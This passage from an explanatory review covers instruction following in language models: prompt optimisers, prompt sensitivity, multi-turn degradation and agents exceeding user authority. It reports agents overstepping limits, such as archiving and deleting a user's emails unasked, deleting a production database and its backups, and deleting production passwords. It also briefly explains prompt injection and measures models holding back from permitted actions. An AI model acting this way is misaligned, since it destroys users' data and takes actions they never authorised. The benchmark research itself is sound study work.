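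In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that conflict between instructions is an important cause of the decline, and built a tool that scores how much conflict a new instruction adds. Vasileva found almost no interference between rules, but she had already filtered out the worst conflicts, which helps explain the difference.

When requirements still conflict, the model's default behavior determines the result. Vasileva also gave the models deliberately impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". In such conflicts, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never followed the ban. A developer who wants the ban followed has to give it priority in the prompt.

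### Choosing which requirements to state

If models already meet some requirements and long lists make them fail to meet others, a developer might get better results by stating only some of them. Yang and colleagues built two *requirements-aware* optimisers, programs that search for a better prompt by testing how well the answers meet each requirement. They ran both on Llama-3.3-70B, starting from prompts with 19 requirements.

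The first, COPRO-R, adapts an optimiser called COPRO, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score well. COPRO-R replaces COPRO's general score from 1 to 10 with the average rate at which answers meet all the requirements, including any that the new prompt leaves out. The prompts it produced tended to group related requirements, merge some and drop a few.

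The second optimiser leaves the wording alone and decides only which requirements to include. With $r_i=1$ if the prompt states requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, it looks for:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\{0,1\}^n} f(r)$$

Here $f(r)$ is the average rate at which the answers meet all the requirements, stated or not. With 19 requirements there are over 500,000 selections, and the optimiser could test only nine, so it used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses a promising selection to test next based on the scores so far.

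| Prompt | Code | Travel | Products | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 299–342 |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% | 207–351 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 220–337 |
| Bayesian selection | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 147–187 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and Bayesian selection gained 3.8, for an overall average of 4.8. Bayesian selection also cut the prompts to roughly half their length. Both methods gained less than one point on travel advice. The paper tested only one model, which follows long lists poorly, so a stronger model might gain less.

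The average also gives every requirement equal weight, so an optimiser could drop a safety warning if that helped the model meet two style requirements. A developer can prevent this by giving vital requirements more weight in the score, or by always keeping them in the prompt and letting the optimiser choose among the rest.

Leaving out a requirement that the model already meets is also risky, because unstated requirements are the most likely to suffer when the model changes. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them after every change of prompt or model. The developer can then add a requirement to the prompt when the model stops meeting it unprompted, and remove it when a later model meets it without the instruction.

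## How wording, format and order change results

Even when a prompt states every requirement, its form can affect the results. *Prompt sensitivity* is variation in results between prompts that mean the same thing but differ in wording, example order or just punctuation. Early experiments found very large effects, and researchers now disagree about how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from vague prompts and crude scoring.

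### Measuring prompt sensitivity

Suppose a model answers four questions under three prompts that mean the same thing, with these results:

| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |

Each prompt scores 75%, so the *spread* (the gap between the best and worst prompts) and the *standard deviation* (how far the scores typically are from their average) are both zero. But only one question in four is answered correctly under all three prompts.

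Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced a measure that detects this. For a group of $k$ related prompts:

$$\text{reliable@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if all } k \text{ answers pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score on a test is the average over all its groups, so reliable@3 in the table is 25%. When $k$ is 1, the measure is ordinary accuracy.

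Another weakness of the spread is that it depends on how many prompts the researchers try. Adding a prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it, and one outlier can account for most of it.

Sensitivity can also change which model looks best. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measure this with Spearman's rank correlation. For $K$ models, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks under two prompts:

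$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if both prompts rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. With four models, swapping only the top two gives $1-12/60=0.8$.

### Bias towards frequent and recent labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews as examples and tried every order. For one set of reviews, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3%, close to guessing, when it came second.

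"Calibrate Before Use" traced much of this variation to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words that were common in its training text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative, so the most recent label outweighed the most frequent one. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

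The first bias also helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On the same topic classification test, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically shift all of a prompt's predictions in the same direction. Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the shift by replacing the query with something that has no content, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Calibration divides each label's probability for a real query by these figures. If a review gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative, the calibrated scores are:

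$$\text{positive: }\frac{0.55}{0.618}\approx 0.89 \qquad \text{negative: }\frac{0.45}{0.382}\approx 1.18$$

The answer changes to negative. The model must now give "positive" a probability above 61.8%, rather than 50%, for that label to be chosen. Calibration subtracts 0.48 from the log odds of "positive" in every prediction made with this prompt, much like correcting a prior.

When the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic after four examples, calibration raised its average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the same model was already accurate, calibration raised accuracy by less than one point.

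Calibration requires the model's probability for each label, which not every commercial service provides. It also assumes that a prompt without content should favour no label. This assumption is reasonable for a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but if 95% of a company's messages are harmless, some bias towards "harmless" may be useful.

### Good orders don't carry over to other models

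Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Accuracy varied less in larger models, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

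An order of examples that works for one model may fail for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When the researchers ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested had a correlation of only 0.05. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that universally good orders are hard to identify. A developer who has tuned the order should therefore test it again after changing models.

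Calibration raised accuracy in these tests too, but results still varied widely between orders. Lu and colleagues noticed that bad orders usually made a model give nearly every input the same label, so they looked for orders that didn't. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, then label those inputs under each order. They scored each order by the *entropy* of its labels, where $p_v$ is the share of inputs given label $v$:

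$$-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Keeping the example orders with the highest entropy raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, without extra labelled data. Like calibration, this method could lower accuracy on a task where one label really is much more common.

Adding more examples didn't solve the problem of order sensitivity for GPT-2, whose context window is short. But *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* found that order matters much less once a prompt contains hundreds of examples.

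### Formats and separators

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only details that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. The largest gap they found between equivalent formats was 76 points, though this doesn't indicate how much results would vary for a typical prompt. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instruction could change how the models ranked. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews both studies.

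Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the single character that separates the examples in standard few-shot tests. They tried 30 characters, including the usual line break. The table shows the spread in scores, in percentage points, on three multiple-choice tests. All the models are post-trained.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
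|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The researchers could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. But the effect depends greatly on the test, and most of these models would look fairly stable from the ARC-Challenge results alone. The larger Llama was more stable than the smaller one on two of the three tests and less stable on the third.

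GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, but two of the 30 separators caused most of it. It scored 33.0% with question marks, 48.9% with colons, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. Some of the lost points may also be correct answers that the scoring software missed. Su and colleagues had already replaced one answer-matching rule because it misread GPT-4o's output.

One experiment examined how a separator could affect results, using a task in which the model looks up a word in a list and returns the value next to it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. The model's attention to the right entry was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, which suggests that a good separator helps it find the relevant part of the prompt.

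Su and colleagues recommend line breaks or exclamation marks, which did well across the smaller models, but the exclamation mark was the third-worst choice for GPT-4o.

Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator raised average accuracy, for example from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen on MMLU, but it didn't reliably make the models less sensitive to the choice of separator. The spread on CommonsenseQA fell from 40 to 18 points for the larger Llama but rose from 29 to 46 for the smaller one, because accuracy improved much more with some separators than with others.

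### Small changes to an instruction

IFEval is a test of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. The best models now score close to 100%, so Dong and colleagues built a harder version, IFEval++, with ten related prompts for each case. For example, when the original prompt requests a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, the related prompts reword the request, add a harmless requirement about paragraphs, or ask for around 450 words instead.

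All 46 models they tested did worse when they had to pass all ten prompts. The largest relative fall was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that scored only 58.0% on the original test and 22.2% on the new one. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score still fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% to 78.4%. Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-27B moving from 17th among the open models on the original test to 7th on the new one.

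These figures overstate sensitivity to wording alone, since many of the related prompts ask for something slightly different. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of groups where only the wording differed, and in 86.5% of groups where the other prompts added a requirement.

The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of prompts, as it does with the number of rules in a list. If GPT-5 failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten in $0.959^{10}$, or 66%, of cases. It actually passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain cases. Some failures may be unrelated to the changes, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random can fail the same prompt on one try and pass it on the next.

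Changing only a number in a prompt can affect the results. Dong and colleagues varied the text length they requested from Qwen3-8B in ten-word steps and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail.

GPT-5 is several generations behind the current models, which may be more reliable.

### How much comes from vague prompts

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use prompts that barely describe the task. A typical one gives a film review followed by "Sentiment:", without listing the allowed answers. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such minimal prompts cause much of the variation in results. It compares ten of them with ten that give a clear instruction and the possible labels, using models with 3 to 13 billion weights.

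On multiple-choice questions, results varied by 20–30% across minimal prompts but only 2–3% across full ones. This is strong evidence that the usual tests exaggerate how unstable a well-prompted model is. The pattern was weaker in text classification. When models classified news by topic, full prompts gave lower accuracy than minimal ones for every model, and in several cases results also varied more across them. Most of those cases involved base models, which often don't follow instructions.

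Adding two examples per label was the most consistently effective remedy, especially with a post-trained model. It reduced sensitivity about as well as calibration did, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Adding calibration to the examples helped only slightly.

With minimal prompts, the model often assigned the labels probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, because it was far more likely to write something else. Comparing two such small probabilities reveals little about what the model would answer, and a small change in the prompt can easily reverse their order.

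### How much comes from scoring

The same problem can arise with multiple-choice questions if the scoring software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" when the model would have begun its answer with a sentence. Software that searches the finished text can also miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring seven models' answers under 12 prompt templates, both with the standard software and with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one.

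On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the standard software scored its answers, and the standard deviation was 28 points. When a language model scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose standard software recognises equivalent formulas, sensitivity to the prompt was low with both scoring methods, so the improvement doesn't depend on using a language model as the judge.

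Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their conclusion holds for average accuracy, but not for individual questions. When people checked 50 questions from each of six tests, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, 52% did. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

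Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed with the template, but the verdict changed for 14% of the questions in the human check. The gains and losses cancelled out, as in the made-up table of four questions. Such changes matter more to someone relying on a particular answer than to someone comparing models, who can largely ignore them.

### What the two explanations leave over

Vague prompts and poor scoring probably account for most of the extreme swings in average accuracy, but for less of the separator results. Su and colleagues used post-trained models and included examples, as Pecher and colleagues recommend, and still found large spreads when the prompt named the separator. Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts and didn't test single characters. Poor scoring is a more plausible explanation for the spreads than vague prompts, because Su and colleagues scored the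 open models by their probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Rescoring the written answers with a language model would show how much of the effect is real.

IFEval++ avoids both problems because its prompts state the requirements and its software checks properties of the response, such as length, instead of looking for an answer. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 90.4% on reworded prompts. That drop includes some random failures, but it is a better estimate of how much wording still affects a strong model than any of the 40-point spreads.

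Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a cause inside the network. Let $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ be the difference between the vectors that two prompts with the same meaning produce in some layer. For small differences, the change in the log probability of the right answer $y$ is limited by:

$$|\Delta\log \pi(y)|\;\le\;\|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\log \pi(y)\|\cdot\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

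The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer responds to changes in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, whereas an image classifier tends to move pictures of the same kind closer together as it processes them. Forcing the vectors to be equal in one layer reduced sensitivity.

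This explanation is still tentative. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one, and the formula is accurate only when the vectors are close together. Making the vectors equal should also make the answers more alike, whatever made them differ. The tests covered only models with up to 4 billion weights.

### Testing on several prompts

A researcher who tests a model with only one prompt can't tell how much of the score is due to that prompt. GPT-4o's scores with different separators had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the score with one randomly chosen separator would typically differ from the overall average by about that much. The average score from ten independently chosen separators would typically be off by only $8.8/\sqrt{10}\approx 2.8$ points. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100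 did.

Averaging improves the measurement but doesn't make the model more reliable. A developer also needs to know how often equivalent prompts give different answers to the same query, which requires comparing the results query by query. Choosing the prompt with the best average may not make the model much more reliable. Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template was rarely the best or worst for every query. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual queries came from the combination of template and query.

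Running several phrasings of a request and combining the answers can reduce the variation. If three phrasings were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. But phrasings often fail on the same hard queries, so the gain would be smaller, and each query takes three runs.

When software can check the answer, the developer can generate several answers and keep one that passes. This worked best of the remedies Dong and colleagues tried on IFEval++. With it, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable open model in their main test. It suits requirements such as length or format better than open questions, whose answers are hard to check automatically.

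### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also fine-tune a model on many phrasings of each task. Sadrieh found that the phrasings partly conflict during training. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings would change the weight in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, which cancels about a fifth of their total size.

Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES removes the smallest weight changes, finds the direction that most of the remaining ones share, and averages only those. Suppose three phrasings produce changes of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 to a weight, all large enough to keep. Ordinary training would change the weight in proportion to their average, 0.1. Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.3 and averages the other two to get 0.3. A second method, Prompt-DARE, removes changes at random rather than by size and enlarges the rest to compensate.

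When Sadrieh fine-tuned all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance in results for individual queries, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on many phrasings raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce that variance. Penalising the model for giving different outputs to different phrasings didn't reliably reduce it either. The penalty made the model consistent on tasks like those in its training data, but not on other tasks.

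Su and colleagues tried a simpler version for separators by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on text in which the separators varied at random. Its MMLU scores then had a spread of 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its average accuracy was lower. Both spreads are far below those of the other models. Without a figure from before the fine-tuning, it is unclear whether training removed the sensitivity or the model had little to begin with.

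## Instructions in long conversations and in agents

Most tests of prompting give a model one complete prompt and score one answer. In practice, people often explain a task bit by bit over a conversation, and as an agent works, its prompt fills up with tool results and the model's own output.

### One instruction spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of giving a model the same information in pieces instead of all at once. They took instructions from existing tests and split each one into short messages called *shards*. In one original word problem, Josh buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages.

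A second model played the user, with access to the whole instruction. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Full instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
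|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Write a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Call software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split into shards and sent one per turn, with scores falling by an average of 39% compared with the full instruction. The models kept about 95% of their normal score when all the shards came in one message, so lost information can't explain the drop. The scoring also favoured the turn-by-turn version, since a model could answer after every turn and its best attempt counted.

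### Lost ability and lost consistency

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts, using the scores $S$ from the ten runs of each instruction:

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

*Aptitude*, $A$, is how well the model does in its best runs. *Unreliability*, $U$, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in its good runs and from 68 to 24 in its bad runs.

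The researchers conclude that the models mostly lost consistency rather than ability, but this pattern follows partly from the definitions. Four of the six tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, and a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten on such a task has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Any fall from near-perfect to moderate success will therefore look like lost consistency. The result does show that the models could usually still complete a given instruction in some runs after it was split.

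The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions, and the resulting answer stays in the prompt and influences everything that follows. If a model guesses the sale price of Josh's house in the second turn, its context already contains a worked solution when the user gives the rise in value. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

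Simple remedies helped only partly. Repeating all the earlier shards in each new message improved results by 15–20%, but they were still worse than with a single prompt. Warning the model that the conversation would be incomplete at first improved results by about 1%. Making the model always choose the most probable token still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. The researchers advise users to have the model gather all their requirements into one instruction, then use that instruction to start a new conversation.

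Splitting instructions across just two messages can make a model less reliable, and this may seem less artificial than revealing one detail at a time. In a smaller test, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two, though these instructions were more complex than most. The simulated user only supplied missing details, whereas a real user can also point out mistakes. Conversation can also help when a request is vague, as it did for GPT-5.5 on ambiguous coding tasks.

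Later work confirms the problem and suggests training can reduce it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy drops of up to 65% in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*. They trained models to keep a short running memory instead of relying on the growing conversation. Training on split arithmetic problems alone also improved results on harder mathematics and questions about long texts. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to hold back in the early turns and then match their own single-prompt answers. It concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable".

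In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead put a mediator between the user and the model to rewrite each message as an explicit instruction. They argue that the failure comes from poor communication, not from a lack of ability in the model, which fits the good scores models got when the shards came in a single message. Laban and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not describe current assistants.

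### Rules that get lost in a long context

An agent's run resembles a long conversation in which most of the text comes from tools. The user might state a limit once, at the start, and the agent might then read hundreds of emails before the limit matters. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) list this among the situations that lead agents to overstep, because a large amount of ordinary material obscures an early detail that set a boundary.

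Some harnesses also condense older text to make room. The agent then loses any rule that the condensed version omits. Prohibitions are easy to leave out because they don't affect the work until the agent is about to break one. Condensing can also help, as Luo and colleagues showed with a running memory they trained, but they measured the accuracy of answers, not whether models obeyed prohibitions.

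There is little evidence on how often condensing the context causes an agent to break a rule. Zhang and colleagues compared three harnesses, two of which condense the context, and agents overstepped at almost the same rate in all three. But the runs lasted at most 35 turns, too few to settle the question. A sensible precaution is to have the software repeat standing rules in the prompt at every step, much as repeating the shards helped in conversations.

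### An instruction also grants authority

A chatbot that misreads an instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can do something in the user's name that the user never agreed to. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Emily asks an agent to go through her work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a good list and nothing important is lost, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails without her approval.

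The damage can be much worse. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a provider of software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, but it acted on the live system and deleted the production database and its backups.

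Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. They started from 44 documented cases and described each one as a contract with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A}=(I,\mathcal{C},\mathcal{O})$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is what counts as completing the task, and $\mathcal{O}$ lists the actions that went beyond the instruction in the original case. The researchers then varied the setting, the possible harm and the source of pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten areas such as travel, finance and healthcare.

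The software in the test didn't block the unauthorised actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. A simulated user replied only when the agent contacted it, and refused any proposal that went too far. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. These 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs.

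| | Stayed within the instruction | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Did not complete it | 6.3% | 1.5% |

Agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5%, for one with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for one with GLM 5.3. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't (19.7%), and a combination's success rate showed no correlation with its rate of overstepping. A test that checks only the finished work would therefore miss most of these failures.

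More reasoning made no overall difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

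The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times with every combination. In 24.3% of cases, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. An agent therefore tends to overstep on the same tasks, unlike the models in split conversations, whose results changed a lot between runs.

The tasks come from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each puts the agent under some pressure to do so. These rates therefore don't mean that one in five everyday requests will end this way. But the scoring counted only the actions listed in $\mathcal{O}$, so it could miss other ways of overstepping.

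### When the instruction itself causes the problem

AuthorizationBench has 14 kinds of pressure, or *triggers*. Five of them come from the user's own instructions or settings:

- The instruction gives a goal but leaves the scope vague, as "tidy up the project folder" does.
- A phrase has two plausible readings, and only one is what the user meant.
- An earlier instruction has expired but still seems to apply.
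- The instruction sets goals that can't all be met and doesn't rank them.
- Two sources of the user's authority conflict, such as a standing setting and a new request.

The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. For instance, the permitted method may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority may make an extra action sound reasonable.

Instructions from different people can also conflict. In many products, the developer writes a *system prompt* that comes before the user's messages. The developer might use it to rule out refunds over a certain amount, while the user asks for a larger one. As with other conflicting requirements, the prompt should specify which instruction takes priority.

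Files, web pages and emails that an agent reads go into the same context as its instructions. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Markers can label the parts, but nothing in next-token prediction firmly separates instructions from material to work on. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this by placing text where a model will read it and may treat it as an instruction.

Agents also overstep without such attacks. Across the 87 pairs of tasks in these tests, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure came from an ordinary circumstance, compared with 17.6% when it came from a malicious text. Developers may have trained models to resist attacks more than to notice the limits of a vague request.

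### Stating the limits and naming the target

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spelling out the limits makes an agent keep to them. Its benchmark generator, OverEager-Gen, produces harmless requests that a careless agent can take too far. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the company's production passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the example deleted the passwords.

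The researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, each with and without a passage stating what the user had agreed to. Removing the passage raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other details at random, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. They had chosen the original scenarios by hand, so the larger figure is best read as the effect where the passage matters most.

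The harness had a larger effect. In 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which by default asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other harnesses, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between OpenHands and two other harnesses, perhaps because they gave agents in all three a way to contact the user.

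*SNARE* (2026) extends this kind of test to 20 combinations of agent and model and reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of tasks. It adapts the scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so this is also not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

Ji and colleagues looked more closely at which missing detail causes the trouble. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 routine operations on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The system and the correct action stayed the same across versions.

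Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs across five combinations of agent and model. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only the runs in which the agent acted. The models were mostly small or old, and the agents could act without anyone's approval.

A vague target did the most harm. The table shows results for the runs in which the agent acted.

| Detail in the request | Safe success when clearest | Safe success when vaguest |
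|---|---|---|
| The target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| The intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |

An agent could often work out what to do with a server if the request named a specific one. When the request mentioned only "the old one" and several servers fitted, the agent usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. Naming the exact target is therefore one of the easiest ways to make such a request safer.

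The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They exceeded the necessary scope far more often when tasks involved shared controls, such as those for network traffic, because changing these affects more than the named target. The rates for the two groups of such tasks were 59.8% and 77.2%, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% for the other groups.

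### Asking permission to act

An agent may need to ask for permission even when it isn't missing any facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a request to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but the user might want to approve a permanent deletion first.

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. Three computer-science students also judged the scenarios, and their answers can be used to count both the times a model acts too freely and the times it is too cautious. The table shows five of the ten models.

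| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students often disagreed with each other, so these figures measure agreement with a small group rather than correctness. The models were also stricter than the students about taking only requested actions. When the instruction no longer requested the proposed action, every model became at least 78 percentage points less likely to take it, while the share of student votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

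An agent can also ask for permission too often. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests, including the important ones.

Reddit users complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that ask needless questions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. Of these, 7.5% were about work outside the task, 4.2% about consequential actions taken without asking and 1.2% about needless questions. These shares don't show how common each problem is. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

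When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for models to carry out with simulated tools, all ten models asked less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two versions differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action and whether the prompt mentioned permission. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model that answers cautiously about an action will be equally cautious when it acts.

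The form of the question also affects whether the model acts. Pochampally answered the models' questions with a plain "yes". The model went on to act 97.5% of the time when it had simply asked for permission, but 33.3% of the time when it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?".

In AuthorizationBench, agents that contacted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. More cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less, so this doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action.

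Written rules work much better than leaving the agent to judge, so "ask before deleting anything permanently" is a better instruction than "be careful". When the prompt contained an explicit policy that settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested followed it 97.3% to 100% of the time. These were short cases with one decision each, and models follow rules less reliably as the list grows.

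### Limits outside the prompt

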